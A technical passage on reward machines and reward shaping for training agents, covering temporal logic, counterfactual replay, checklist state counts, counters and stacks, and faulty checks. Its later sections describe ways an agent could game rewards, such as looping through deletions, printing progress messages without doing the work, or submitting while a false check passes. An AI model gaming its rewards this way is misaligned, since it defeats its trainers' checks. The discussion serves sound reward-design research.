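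$$\big(\neg m \;\,\mathsf{U}\;\, (b \wedge \neg m)\big) \;\wedge\; \mathsf{F}\,(m \wedge d \wedge v).$$

The left half requires the schema to stay unmigrated until a step at which a backup exists and the schema is still unmigrated. The right half requires the other three checks to all pass at the same step. The machine in the table accepts exactly the traces that satisfy this formula.

Software can translate any such formula into an automaton. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) proposes translating this and other formal languages into reward machines, so that one set of learning methods can serve them all. The translated machine can give a reward of 1 on entering an accepting state and 0 otherwise, as *Skill Machines* (2022) describes.

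Some order rules are easier to state about the past, such as the rule that whenever the schema is new, a backup must have existed at an earlier step. *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, 2020) shows that a logic with only past-looking operators can express the same requirements as a future-looking one, and that computing the automaton then takes exponentially less work. The designer has to write the rule about the past from the start, since converting a future-looking formula also takes a lot of computation.

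The logic can express somewhat less than the machines can. A two-state machine can check that an agent has toggled maintenance mode an even number of times, but no formula built from these four operators can. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, close this gap with a richer logic that requires essentially no more computation. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that temporal logic over infinite sequences can express objectives that reward machines can't. This limit applies to processes that never end, so it doesn't affect agents, whose rollouts all end.

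### Replaying a step from every machine state

A learner that knows the machine's transitions can keep a separate policy or table of values for each machine state, since the best action in the same workspace may differ before and after an event. It can also learn about several machine states from a single step.

Suppose an agent must warn the shop's staff before taking the system offline, and the workspace keeps no record of the warning. The machine starts in the state "not warned" and moves to "warned" when the agent sends the warning. Taking the system offline then completes the task and earns a reward of 1. If the agent takes the system offline without a warning, the machine moves to the rejecting state.

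Suppose the agent makes this mistake on its first attempt. It goes offline from "not warned" and earns 0. The workspace would have responded in the same way if the agent had sent the warning earlier, and the transition table gives the reward for that case. The learner can therefore add an experience that never happened, in which the agent went offline from "warned" and earned 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this a counterfactual experience and generate one for every machine state after every step.

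With Q-learning, a learning rate of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the added experience raises the value of going offline in the "warned" state from 0 to 0.5. The next time the agent sends a warning, the value of doing so rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Without replay, the agent would need one complete success to learn the value of going offline, and would then have to send another warning before the value of warning rose above 0.

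Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these experiences still converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. This holds because the machine state never affects the workspace, so each invented experience has the same probabilities as a real one.

Replay helps less when the workspace already records the same information as the machine. In the database migration, an invented experience may combine $u_3$ with a workspace in which the agent hasn't migrated any tables. This pair never occurs in a rollout, so learning its value wastes computation.

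Replay is difficult for a language-model agent because the model chooses each command after reading the whole transcript so far, which in the example contains no warning. To replay the command from "warned", the training code would have to insert a warning and the reply to it. The model might then have written a different command, or different commands afterwards. Q-learning can still use such an experience because it uses only the result of the action. Policy-gradient training reinforces text in proportion to how likely the current model is to produce it, so it would need to correct for the changed probabilities, and these corrections multiply across tokens. If each token of a 200-token command is 2% less likely after the edit, the whole command is only 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, as likely as before. A few replays would then carry almost all the weight and make the updates very noisy.

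The separate values for each machine state are easier to carry over. Group-relative training could compare each action only with others taken in the same machine state, much as PGPO compares actions after the same observation. A designer could also write the machine state into the agent's prompt, for example as "The backup is complete, and the next stage is the migration."

### Values over machine states as a potential

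Since the reward is Markov over pairs (s, u), the policy-invariance theorem covers potentials that depend on u. Such a potential can measure progress through an ordered task. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute one automatically by treating the machine as a small environment in which the learner can choose any label it likes:

$$v(u) = \max_{\sigma}\big[\delta_r(u,\sigma) + \gamma\, v(\delta_u(u,\sigma))\big],$$

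with v = 0 in terminal states. The equation leaves out how long each event takes in the real environment.

For the migration machine, the maximum includes labels in which several checks turn true at once, and a jump straight to the accepting state would give $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ the same value of 1. If the calculation allows only one new milestone per step, then at γ = 0.9 the values are

$$v(u_3) = 1,\quad v(u_2) = 0.9,\quad v(u_1) = 0.81,\quad v(u_0) = 0.729.$$

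The natural potential is Φ = v, which rises as the agent makes progress. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead set Φ = −v and explain that the negation encourages the agent to move towards completion. The two signs give these shaping rewards, γΦ(u′) − Φ(u):

| Step | Φ = v | Φ = −v |
|---|---|---|
| Idles in $u_0$ | −0.0729 | +0.0729 |
| Takes the backup | 0 | 0 |
| Idles in $u_1$ | −0.081 | +0.081 |
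| Migrates the schema | 0 | 0 |
| Drops a table in $u_2$ | −0.171 | +0.171 |
| Loads the data | 0 | 0 |
| Idles in $u_3$ | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Verifies the totals | −1 | +1 |
| Migrates without a backup | −0.729 | +0.729 |

With the negative sign, the immediate rewards favor the wrong actions. Idling earns more than taking the backup, and breaking the order rule earns 0.729 at once. The same pattern appears in an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, in which an agent in an office must fetch coffee and deliver it without stepping on any decorations. The agent earns 0.09 for each idle step before it has the coffee, 0.1 for each idle step afterwards, 0 for fetching the coffee, and 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration. Toro Icarte and colleagues see the rise from 0.09 to 0.1 as an incentive, and they acknowledge that the reward for breaking decorations is a drawback.

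The optimal policies are still the same under both signs, because the potential differences telescope. With Φ = −v, their discounted sum is 0.729 for an agent that breaks the rule at once, for one that idles forever, and for one that completes the migration in four steps, whose final shaping reward of 1 is discounted to 0.9³ = 0.729. Only the outcome reward distinguishes these agents. But an algorithm that credits each step with only its own reward would learn to drop tables under the negative sign.

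The negative sign may still have helped in the paper's gridworlds because Toro Icarte and colleagues set every initial Q-value to 2, although no policy for the coffee task can earn more than 1. By Wiewiora's equivalence, shaping with Φ = −v is the same as starting an unshaped learner at 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 before the coffee and 2 − 1 = 1 after it. These values are much closer to the true ones, so the learner spends less time lowering overestimates. With Φ = v, the equivalent unshaped learner would have started at 2.9 and 3. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

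A smaller problem with a positive potential is that the last step of the migration earns 1 − 1 = 0, so the learner gets no positive reward for reaching the goal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) keeps its potential below 0.9 when the goal reward is 1, which leaves at least 0.1 for the final step.

At γ = 1, the usual setting for language-model agents, this method gives a value of 1 to every machine state from which the agent can still succeed, so the potential is flat until the rollout ends and provides almost no information. A designer can compute v with γ = 0.9 and still use γ = 1 in the shaping term, since the theorem allows any Φ. With Φ = v, taking the backup earns a shaping reward of 0.081, migrating the schema 0.09 and loading the data 0.1. Assigning 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 to the four states by hand would work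 just as well.

When group-relative training uses rollout totals, failed rollouts still need different terminal potentials to receive different rewards. Suppose two agents complete everything except the totals before running out of budget, but only one took the backup first. Three of the four checks pass in each workspace, so a potential based on the share of passing checks is 0.75 for both. A potential over machine states is 0.75 for the agent that followed the order and, if the rejecting state has a potential of 0, 0 for the other. Keeping these values at the end of a rollout changes the objective in the same way as Hu and colleagues' partial credit. The rejecting state's potential shouldn't exceed that of $u_0$, or an agent could gain by breaking the rule.

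A potential of this kind is constant between events. Li, Klassen and colleagues note that it therefore gives the agent no guidance where events are rare, so they use learned estimates of progress towards each event to guide the agent in between. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) uses the automaton only to rank rollouts, mainly by how many subgoals the agent completed in the correct order, and then fits a reward function to the rankings. This avoids having to choose values for the machine states.

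### Results from gridworlds to language models

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested their methods on small simulated tasks with error-free event detectors. Every learner received the machine state as part of its input, so the comparisons show what the machine's structure adds beyond making the reward Markov.

In the office gridworld, Q-learning with counterfactual experiences quickly reached optimal behaviour on four tasks and learned far faster than plain Q-learning. The gap was larger in a grid based on Minecraft, where the agent had to gather materials and use tools in a partly fixed order. Plain Q-learning made almost no progress there. The advantage also held in a continuous environment where the agent had to touch coloured balls in sequence.

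Another method trained a separate policy for each transition in the reward machine and a higher-level policy to choose among them. It learned fastest at first but often settled on worse behaviour. In the office, it goes to the nearest coffee machine even when a different one makes the whole trip shorter. Training that credits each step with only its own reward leads to the same greedy behaviour.

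In experiments with a simulated running robot, the best method depended on the task. In one task, the robot had 1,000 steps to run laps between two points and earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap. With counterfactual experience it completed about nine laps, because heading for one end often taught it something useful about reaching the other. With separate policies it completed about six, because it ran into each turn at full speed and overshot. The standard algorithm did no better than random after 30 million steps. In the other task, the robot had to pass five points in a row and earned the reward only at the last. Counterfactual experience rarely included any reward there, and separate policies did best.

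Shaping with Φ = −v helped Q-learning in the gridworlds, with and without counterfactual experience, but not in the continuous environments. Training on all the Minecraft-like tasks together took 49 minutes with counterfactual experience and 1.3 minutes without it, for the same number of environment steps.

In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) train game-playing and robotic agents using reward machines that are written by a language model and can contain mistakes. Each machine state has a short description, such as "pick up a blue key", and the agent receives a numerical encoding of that text. When one agent trained on up to ten tasks at once, it did well only with both the machine's rewards and these descriptions; with the rewards alone, it struggled because it had no information about which subgoal was active. This supports putting the machine state in a language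 model's prompt, although the agents in these experiments were much smaller networks than language models.

Elkoussy and Perez did train a language model on order rules. They used GRPO on a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with 300 short procedures. Half of the reward was the weighted share of rules that the rollout satisfied, a quarter was for the correct answer, and a quarter was for similarity to a reference sequence of calls. On the full benchmark:

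| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 13.4% | 57.2% |
| Weighted share of rules satisfied | 56.2% | 77.5% |
| Average number of tool calls | 50.5 | 9.1 |

The model also improved on 39 tasks involving kinds of procedure it hadn't seen in training, from 7.7% to 46.2% correct. It still solved none of the tasks that combined nested loops with branching. The comparison is with the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the order rules and how much from the other half of the reward.

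Unlike the migration machine, this reward can also give partial credit after a violation. If the four milestones and the order rule had equal weight, an agent that migrated before taking the backup could still score 0.8 on the rules, whereas the machine's rejecting state would give it 0. Partial credit suits a rule whose violation makes the work somewhat worse, but a shop that could have lost all its order records would probably prefer the rejecting state.

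## Unordered checklists and counted milestones in reward machines

The machine for the database migration needed only a few states because its milestones came in a fixed order. If an agent may complete them in any order, the machine has to track which ones are complete, and each additional milestone can double the number of states. A finite machine can also count only up to a fixed maximum, such as five.

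### How many states a checklist needs

Suppose a machine rewards an agent for completing all ten milestones of a task, and none of the milestones leaves a record in the workspace. If the order is fixed, the machine only has to track how many are complete, from 0 to 10, so it needs 11 states. If the order is free, it needs a state for each possible set of completed milestones. Each milestone is either complete or not, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, add that an agent looking for the best order may have to explore up to N! orders for N milestones, which is 3,628,800 for ten.

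No machine with fewer states works. If two sets of completed milestones differ, one of them, A, contains a milestone x that the other, B, lacks. If one agent has completed A and another B, and both then complete every milestone missing from A, the first agent has finished but the second still lacks x. A machine that used the same state for A and B would have to reward both agents or neither.

If the milestones form two independent chains of five, each with a fixed order, the agent can be at any of six positions in each chain, so the machine needs 6 × 6 = 36 states.

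In general, the machine needs one state per downset, which is a set of milestones that contains every prerequisite of its members. It also needs a rejecting state if violating the order should end the attempt. According to *Faster polynomial-space algorithms for poset problems* (2026), a set is a downset if and only if it is a prefix of some valid order. An agent that respects the order can therefore reach every downset and no other set.

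For independent groups of milestones, the state counts multiply. If all of one group must come before all of another, the state counts add, minus 1 because having finished the first group and not having started the second are the same state. A backup followed by nine milestones in any order needs 2 + 512 − 1 = 513 states.

| Order among ten milestones | Machine states | Valid orders |
|---|---|---|
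| Fixed | 11 | 1 |
| Two independent chains of five | 36 | 252 |
| Zigzag: each even-numbered milestone needs both its neighbours | 144 | 50,521 |
| Five independent ordered pairs | 243 | 113,400 |
| One milestone first, then nine in any order | 513 | 362,880 |
| Any order | 1,024 | 3,628,800 |

*Exponential functions of finite posets and the number of extensions* (2018) reports that the zigzag count is a Fibonacci number. For m ordered pairs among n items, *Exact exponential algorithms for two poset problems* (2019) gives the formula 2ⁿ⁻²ᵐ · 3ᵐ. Each pair contributes a factor of 3 because it rules out one of its four combinations. The last column counts routes through the machine. *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than $2^n$* (2026) describes the standard method, which goes through the downsets from smallest to largest and adds up the ways to reach each one.

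For larger tasks, what matters most is the width, the size of the largest set of milestones with no required order between any two of them. A theorem by Dilworth states that a partial order of width w splits into w chains. If the chains have lengths ℓ₁, …, ℓ_w, the number of states is at most

$$(\ell_1+1)(\ell_2+1)\cdots(\ell_w+1).$$

*The Parametric Closure Problem* (2015) uses this bound and gives the example of a software repository, whose version history has width at most the number of developers if each developer keeps a single branch. A reward machine needs at most 2,601 states to track two chains of 50 milestones, but about 10³⁰ to track 100 unordered milestones.

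### Fixing an order to save states

A designer could impose an order that the task doesn't require, which would reduce 1,024 states to 11. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) tests how such restrictions affect performance. In a grid based on Minecraft, an agent has to collect gold or a gem. Gold requires a bridge, made from wood and either iron or grass, and the gem requires an axe. The paper compares machines that allow a single plan with a machine that allows all of them. It proves that the best policy under the permissive machine is at least as good as the best policy under any single-plan machine.

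On one map, the agent with the permissive machine went for the gem and finished in 60 steps. An agent whose machine allowed only the grass bridge took 63 steps, and one whose machine allowed only the iron bridge couldn't complete the task after 10 million training steps. However, the agent with the permissive machine learned more slowly in all three of the paper's tasks.

The paper's construction also uses more states than necessary because it assigns different states to different orders of the same items. For ten unordered items, it would produce 6,235,302 states. Merging states that contain the same items reduces this to 1,024.

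### When the workspace keeps the record

If checks on the current state can verify every item, the designer doesn't need a reward machine, because a weighted sum of the checks is already a potential over the workspace. The files and databases record which of the 1,024 combinations holds, so the training code only runs ten checks and adds up the weighted results.

A designer can check whether a proposed machine's next state depends only on the current label and not on its current state. If so, the machine stores nothing useful. Memory is necessary when an event leaves no trace, when order matters, or when the agent should keep credit for a milestone it later loses. Only the items concerned need it. If eight of ten unordered items are files that must exist at the end and the other two are messages that leave no record, the machine needs four states for the messages, and checks cover the files.

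Plain checklists can provide rewards for training language-model agents. *CM2* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter tool-using model this way, evaluating it on many criteria but assigning rewards sparsely. The model outscored the same model after supervised fine-tuning on three tool-use benchmarks, by 12 points on ToolSandbox, 8 on τ²-Bench, and 10 on BFCL-V4. This comparison measures the effect of the whole training method, not of the checklist alone.

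### One small machine per item

When the items do need memory, a designer can run ten two-state machines side by side and add their rewards. Each machine gives its item's weight as reward when it moves from "not done" to "done". The designer writes down only 20 states. Together the machines have 1,024 possible combinations of states, but the program stores the current one as ten bits and doesn't need to list the others.

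A sum of separate rewards can't express everything. Let f(A) be the total reward after the agent has completed the set A. If each item has its own machine, any two items i and j satisfy

$$f(\{i,j\}) + f(\varnothing) = f(\{i\}) + f(\{j\}).$$

If two items have separate reward machines whose rewards are added, the total for completing both items plus the total for completing neither must equal the sum of the totals for completing each one alone. Separate machines therefore can't give a bonus of 1 only for completing both items, since that would require 1 + 0 = 0 + 0. They also can't give a single bonus of 1 when either item is enough, since that would require 1 + 0 = 1 + 1. Nor can they make one item count only after the other, because neither machine has access to the other's state.

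*Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) defines a combined machine that can pay the all-items bonus. Its states are pairs of component states, and it gives a reward of 1 when every component has reached a terminal state. In code, this is one additional line that tests whether all ten flags $f_i$ are on. The matching potential is

$$\Phi = \sum_i w_i f_i + w_{\text{all}} \prod_i f_i.$$

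If the outcome reward already requires every item, it serves as the bonus and the designer can leave out the last term.

Another approach moves the memory out of the machine states. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) labels transitions with conditions such as "the agent has visited every yellow checkpoint". One state can then cover the whole checklist, but the machine has to keep a buffer of everything observed since it entered that state. A smaller machine is also easier for software to infer from recorded rollouts, because the number of possible transitions grows with the square of the number of states. Counting a rejecting state, there are 110 pairs of states for ten ordered milestones and more than a million for ten unordered ones. Levina and colleagues object that a single state gives the agent no guidance about the remaining items.

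### Learning with many machine states

The number of states matters most to learners that keep separate values for each state. Levina and colleagues trained agents to deliver two to eight boxes in any order, carrying one at a time. With more than five boxes, the ordinary reward machines exceeded the available memory, partly because they had duplicate states for different orders of the same boxes. Merging these duplicates allowed Q-learning with counterfactual experiences to handle eight boxes.

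Their own method learns one policy per box and a table of the expected number of steps to the end. If starting with box 1 would take 12 steps in total and starting with box 2 would take 10, the agent goes to box 2 first. This method learned faster than the counterfactual method on eight boxes, and its running time grew linearly with the number of boxes instead of exponentially, although the table can still become large. In another task, where the agent had to touch moving balls, a fixed reward of 1 per ball produced worse routes because each policy reached its ball without preparing for the next. Making the reward depend on the length of the whole episode corrected this.

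A language model doesn't keep a separate table for each machine state, but it still has to work out from its transcript which items remain. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) tested whether small recurrent networks learn to track a hidden automaton when reward comes only at the end. The automaton's state was a number's remainder on division by k. Allchin measured how well a simple classifier could read the current state from the network, relative to a network trained to predict that state. The network reached most of the comparison network's score for k = 2 and 3, but only 31% of it for k = 11.

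Adding potential differences based on the true automaton state brought the networks close to the reference for parity and for k = 3. This is another reason to put the machine state in the agent's prompt. Allchin also found that automata in which no event merges two states are especially hard to learn, and 86 of 103 failed the test. Checklists do merge states, since completing an item leads to "done" whether or not the agent had completed it before, but some automata that merge states failed too.

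### Repeated and distinct counts

If "edit any five files" means any five edits, the machine needs six states, one for each count from 0 to 5. An agent can then collect the reward by changing the same file five times.

"Edit five different files" requires the machine to track which files the agent has edited. In a repository with 100 files, there are 4,087,976 sets of fewer than five files, so the machine needs 4,087,977 states including the final one. A program could store the file names in a set instead. If the edits have to survive until the end, the program doesn't need to store the set, because it can compare the repository with its original version to find which files have changed. Ardon and colleagues' buffer also ignores repeats, so it suits "visit every checkpoint" but not "make five edits".

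No finite reward machine can represent "send as many replies as there are requests", because the number of requests has no upper bound and the earlier argument about database transactions applies. The six-state machine is a counterexample to the broader claim in *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) that finite machines can't solve any problem that involves counting visits to a state.

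### Adding counters

A counting reward automaton adds one or more counters to a finite machine. Each transition can increase or decrease a counter by a constant, but the counter can't go below zero. The machine can test only whether a counter is zero, and this test can affect both the next state and the reward.

Bester and colleagues use the pattern AᴺBCᴺ, meaning some number of A events, one B, and then exactly as many C events as there were A events. For a support agent, A could be opening a request, B closing the inbox, and C sending a reply:

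| Step | Action | Event | Machine state after | Counter | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens a request | A | collecting | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Opens another request | A | collecting | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Closes the inbox | B | replying | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | Sends a reply | C | replying | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | Sends another reply | C | accepting | 0 | 1 |

The same machine works for any number of requests. But it counts only replies, so if there are two customers, an agent that answers one twice and ignores the other earns the same reward as one that answers both. Preventing this requires tracking which requests the agent has answered.

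Bester and colleagues adapt counterfactual experiences to reward machines with counters. In the basic version, every real step produces an update for each combination of machine state and counter values. If a rollout has at most 100 steps and each counter rises by at most 1 per step, two counters can have about 10,000 combinations of values per machine state. Bester and colleagues suggest limiting the updates to counter values that have actually occurred.

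In one of their experiments, an agent in an office had to collect a random number of letters, make one coffee for each recipient and deliver everything. The counting automaton needed three non-terminal states and two counters regardless of the number of letters, while the equivalent reward machine grew with the maximum number of letters. The agent with the counting automaton also learned faster. In an experiment with the letter pattern AᴺBCDᴺ, the agent with the counting automaton needed fewer samples than agents with reward machines, but those agents had to learn a separate policy for each N.

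A single finite machine with the same upper limit on N would have the same combinations of state and count as the counting automaton. For rollouts of limited length, the counting automaton's main benefit is therefore a shorter specification that covers every N. Any advantage in learning depends on how the algorithm uses that specification.

### Adding a stack

A counter can check how many changes an agent has undone, but a stack can also check the order. Suppose an agent has to switch off the alerts, stop the job queue, install an update, and then undo the first two changes in reverse. A pushdown reward machine handles the rollout as follows:

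| Step | Action | Operation | Stack after, top first | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switches off the alerts | add "alerts" | alerts | 0 |
| 2 | Stops the queue | add "queue" | queue, alerts | 0 |
| 3 | Installs the update | start undoing | queue, alerts | 0 |
| 4 | Restarts the queue | remove "queue" | alerts | 0 |
| 5 | Switches the alerts back on | remove "alerts" | empty | 1 |

If the agent switched the alerts back on at step 4, the action wouldn't match the top of the stack and the machine would reject the rollout. Two counters, one for each kind of open change, would accept both orders.

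Varricchione and colleagues compare pushdown reward machines, which use a stack, with counting machines. A machine with one stack can express strictly more than a machine with one counter, and strictly less than a machine with two. Two counters can imitate a stack by encoding its contents as a number, but the number can be enormous. They show that to repeat a binary sequence of length n in reverse, any counting machine needs at least on the order of 2ⁿ combinations of counter values, because each sequence requires different behaviour later.

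This affected their experiments with the treasure maze. An agent that saw only the top of the stack learned the task in mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. Agents that saw the entire stack, or that used a counting automaton with ordinary Q-learning, learned it only in the smallest maze. Agents that used the counting automaton with counterfactual experiences did not learn it in any maze. Time limits probably contributed to the counting agents' failures, because encoding the path took exponentially many counter operations.

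The top-of-stack agent and the counting agent with counterfactual experiences did about equally well on Bester and colleagues' letter task, where only the number of events matters. In another experiment, agents trained on four deliveries completed eight in testing, but only if they used separate policies for the individual deliveries. For a language-model agent, a prompt line such as "Next change to undo: restart the queue" would be equivalent to access to the top of the stack.

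### Rewarding a falling number

Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Numeric Reward Machines*, extend reward machines to quantities such as the distance to a target. One version pays r each time the distance falls and R on arrival, but doesn't charge for moving away. A step away and back then earns r on the second step and delays R by two steps. It is unprofitable only if

$$\gamma r < (1-\gamma^2)R, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r < \frac{1-\gamma^2}{\gamma}\,R.$$

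With R = 1, the limit is about 0.21 at γ = 0.9 and 0.02 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1, no positive r is safe, which is the bicycle problem again. Levina and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by setting r = 0.1 and R = 1,000, and the agents found the shortest paths.

Another version gives a reward of −d at every step, where d is the current distance. It worked with one target, but agents that had to visit several targets in order settled on worse routes until the designers raised the final reward from 0 to 10,000 or more. The paper doesn't explain why. A likely reason is that reaching one target resets d to the distance to the next. At γ = 0.9, moving back and forth beside the first target forever gives a total discounted penalty of about 15, while walking to a second target 20 cells away gives one of more than 100. Both versions still sped up learning compared with a standard reward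 machine and automatic shaping.

### Items that the agent can lose

Levina and colleagues (2025) assume that the number of remaining items in their reward machines never rises, and their agents can't drop a box. Software agents can delete files and break tests, so a checklist machine needs transitions that go backwards. If the machine's state is the set A of completed items, the event "lost i" should lead to A without i.

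If the reward for each transition is the change in a potential over machine states, the rewards around every loop sum to zero at γ = 1, as they do with a potential over the workspace.

Writing the transition rewards by hand is riskier, even if every deletion has a penalty. Suppose an agent has to write documentation and tests. The designer gives a reward of 1 for each, plus 1 more for writing the tests when the documentation already exists. Deleting an item subtracts whatever reward the agent would get for adding it back at that point. The agent can write the documentation, write the tests, delete the documentation and then delete the tests, for rewards of 1, 2, −1 and −1. This returns it to the starting state with a net reward of 1, and it can repeat the cycle to collect more.

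| Action | Items after | Hand-written reward | Potential after | Potential difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the documentation | documentation | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| Writes the tests | both | +2 | 3 | +2 |
| Deletes the documentation | tests | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Deletes the tests | none | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | | +1 | | 0 |

The hand-written rewards add up to 1 over every loop because the two items earn 3 in one order and 2 in the other. If only one item changes per step, a designer can rule out all such loops by checking that losing an item subtracts exactly the reward that regaining it would add, and that any two items earn the same total in either order, whatever else is complete. For ten items, the second check covers 11,520 cases (45 pairs times 256 combinations of the other items), which a program can test almost instantly. If the designer wants to reward writing the documentation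 first, the machine state has to record the order.

Some required transitions remove items. In the Minecraft-like grid, building an iron bridge uses up the wood and the iron. If the wood, the iron and the bridge each have a potential of 1, building the bridge gives a shaping reward of 1 − 2 = −1. Raising the bridge's potential to 3 changes that reward to +1, and the shaping rewards around a loop still sum to zero.

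Losses can also increase the number of states. An agent with two chains of five milestones might lose the second item of a chain while the third, fourth and fifth remain. This set isn't a downset, so the 36-state machine has no state for it, and representing every such loss could require all 1,024 states. The designer can keep 36 states by moving the chain back to position 1, which removes credit for the later items until the agent repairs the second. With a potential of 0.1 per position, the agent loses 0.4 if the chain was complete. If state checks after the repair confirm that the later items still hold, the machine can return directly to position 5 and restore the 0.4. If the later items were events that left no record, the machine has to store them separately or require the agent to repeat them.

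## State checks, event labels and the cost of false positives

A state check usually tests for something easier to detect than the milestone. In the migration example, the shop needs a backup from which it could restore its order records, but the check only tests whether a backup file exists and opens, so a backup of an empty database passes. The harm from such a false positive depends on how long it lasts and on which rule turns the check into reward.

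### Three kinds of false positive

The backup check can go wrong in three ways:

- True at the start: last month's backup is still on the disk, so the check passes before the agent has done anything.
- Briefly true: the backup program creates an empty archive, which opens, but a few steps later it runs out of disk space and deletes the archive.
- Lastingly true: the agent backs up the wrong database, and the file is still there when the rollout ends.

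Suppose the agent never makes a proper backup, the check is worth 1, and γ = 1. The reward machine in the last column gives a reward of 1 for moving from "no backup" to "backup taken" and has no transition back.

| Backup check | First-achievement bonus | Difference, terminal potential kept | Difference, terminal potential zero | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True at the start | 1 if the flag starts off, 0 if the code runs the check before the first action | 0 | −1 | 1, and the machine advances at step 1 |
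| Briefly true | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, and the machine stays advanced |
| Lastingly true | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, and the machine stays advanced |
| Correct (a real backup) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the terminal potential is kept, the differences sum to $c(s_T) - c(s_0)$, where $c$ is 1 if the check passes and 0 otherwise. For the three false positives this is 1 − 1, 0 − 0 and 1 − 0, so differencing cancels the first two but not the third. Setting the terminal potential to zero cancels the third, but only because it also cancels the reward for a real backup. The −1 in the first row is the same for every rollout from that start, so comparing rollouts within the group removes it.

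Both cancellations have limits. If last month's backup already passes the check, an agent that makes a proper new one gets no reward for it. The designer has to fix the check, for example by requiring a file newer than the start of the rollout. The reward for a brief false positive cancels only if the false positive ends before the rollout does. An agent that submits while the empty archive exists keeps the reward of 1, and training could reinforce that timing. An algorithm that credits each step with only its own reward would also reinforce starting the faulty backup program, because the deduction comes at a later step.

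Designers can find checks that are true at the start by running them on the untouched workspace. Some, such as pass-to-pass tests, pass by design and can be left out of the potential, as Ma and colleagues did. The check behind the outcome reward can also be true at the start. Suppose a customer asks for a refund that the shop's rules forbid. The correct final database is the unchanged one, so a checker that only compares databases passes an agent that does nothing. Differencing the milestones doesn't help here, but the checker could also require a message to the customer that explains the refusal.

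In a reward machine, one false event can do permanent damage even if every later label is correct, but only where the machine relies on its memory of earlier events or stops. In the migration machine, a false report of a backup moves the machine from $u_0$ to $u_1$, and the agent can then migrate without a backup, finish the work and collect the full reward. A false report of a migrated schema in $u_0$ sends a sound rollout to the rejecting state. A false report of loaded data in $u_2$ usually does no lasting harm, because the machine recomputes its position among $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ from the current checks at every step.

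### Fifty steps with a 2% error rate

Consider a machine that waits for four events in a fixed order and never moves back. At each step, only the event it is waiting for can advance it. Suppose the detector falsely reports that event on 2% of the steps when it hasn't happened, and that errors on different steps are independent. If the agent does nothing for 50 steps, the chance of at least one wrong advance is

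$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.636.$$

An agent that completes the fourth event at step 50 does slightly better. A false report is possible on 46 steps, so the chance is about 61%.

The number of false reports in n steps follows a binomial distribution, which also gives the chance that the idle agent reaches the accepting state through four false advances:

| Steps | At least one wrong advance | All four advances wrong |
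|---|---|---|
| 50 | 63.6% | 1.8% |
| 200 | 98.2% | 56.9% |

The detector needs a false-positive rate of about 0.1% per step to keep the chance of any wrong advance in 50 steps below 5%. Alternatively, with a 2% false-positive rate, advancing only after two reports in a row lowers that chance to about 1.9%.

That second remedy depends on the independence assumption, which rarely holds for state checks written as code. Running the same check twice on an unchanged workspace normally gives the same answer, so a second report adds no evidence. Such checks also have fewer opportunities for error. If the agent changes the backup folder on only five of the 50 steps, and each change has a 2% chance of causing a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 10%. But a false positive then persists until the folder changes again.

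In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) measured how label errors affect a reward machine in a grid world where an agent visits coloured shapes. They flipped each of five labels at random, so some events went missing and others appeared falsely. With a 2% chance of a flip per label and step, the machine state became wrong in 46% of episodes on a task with six objects to visit in colour order, and in 37% on a task with three colours to visit while avoiding triangles. With a 0.5% chance, the figures fell to 15% and 11%. These rates are not directly comparable with the 63.6% above, because many flips don't match any transition out of the current state.

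### Credit for printed messages

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, used a program's printed output as evidence of its progress. They trained a three-billion-parameter model to write programs for 12 machine-learning competitions. Many programs crashed, and the competition score alone couldn't distinguish a program that failed to load its data from one that failed while saving its predictions.

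A second, frozen copy of the model adds print statements to each program before it runs. It is instructed to use seven messages, including "loaded data", "defined model" and "trained model", and to place each one after the operation it describes. A program that fails completely earns −10, and each message that a text search finds in the output adds 0.1. If the program runs and produces a valid submission, it earns the competition score instead, which is generally between −1 and 1.

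The frozen copy is necessary because an agent that inserted its own messages could earn credit by printing "trained model" without training anything. A judge model that reads the agent's account of its own work can be fooled the same way. The frozen copy doesn't fully prevent this if the search covers everything the program prints, because the agent can still write such a line into its program. It could learn the wording because Yang and colleagues sometimes show it an earlier program's output and ask for an improvement.

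The scale of the rewards limits the damage, because seven messages, each counted once, raise a failed program's reward only to −9.3, far below that of a typical valid submission. But if the code counted every occurrence, a program could print "training loss:" a hundred times, crash and earn 0. The gap also disappears on tasks where a lower score is better, because the reward is then the score with its sign reversed. On one such task, the untrained model's submissions averaged 11.48. A valid submission with that score would earn −11.48, less than a program that couldn't import its packages.

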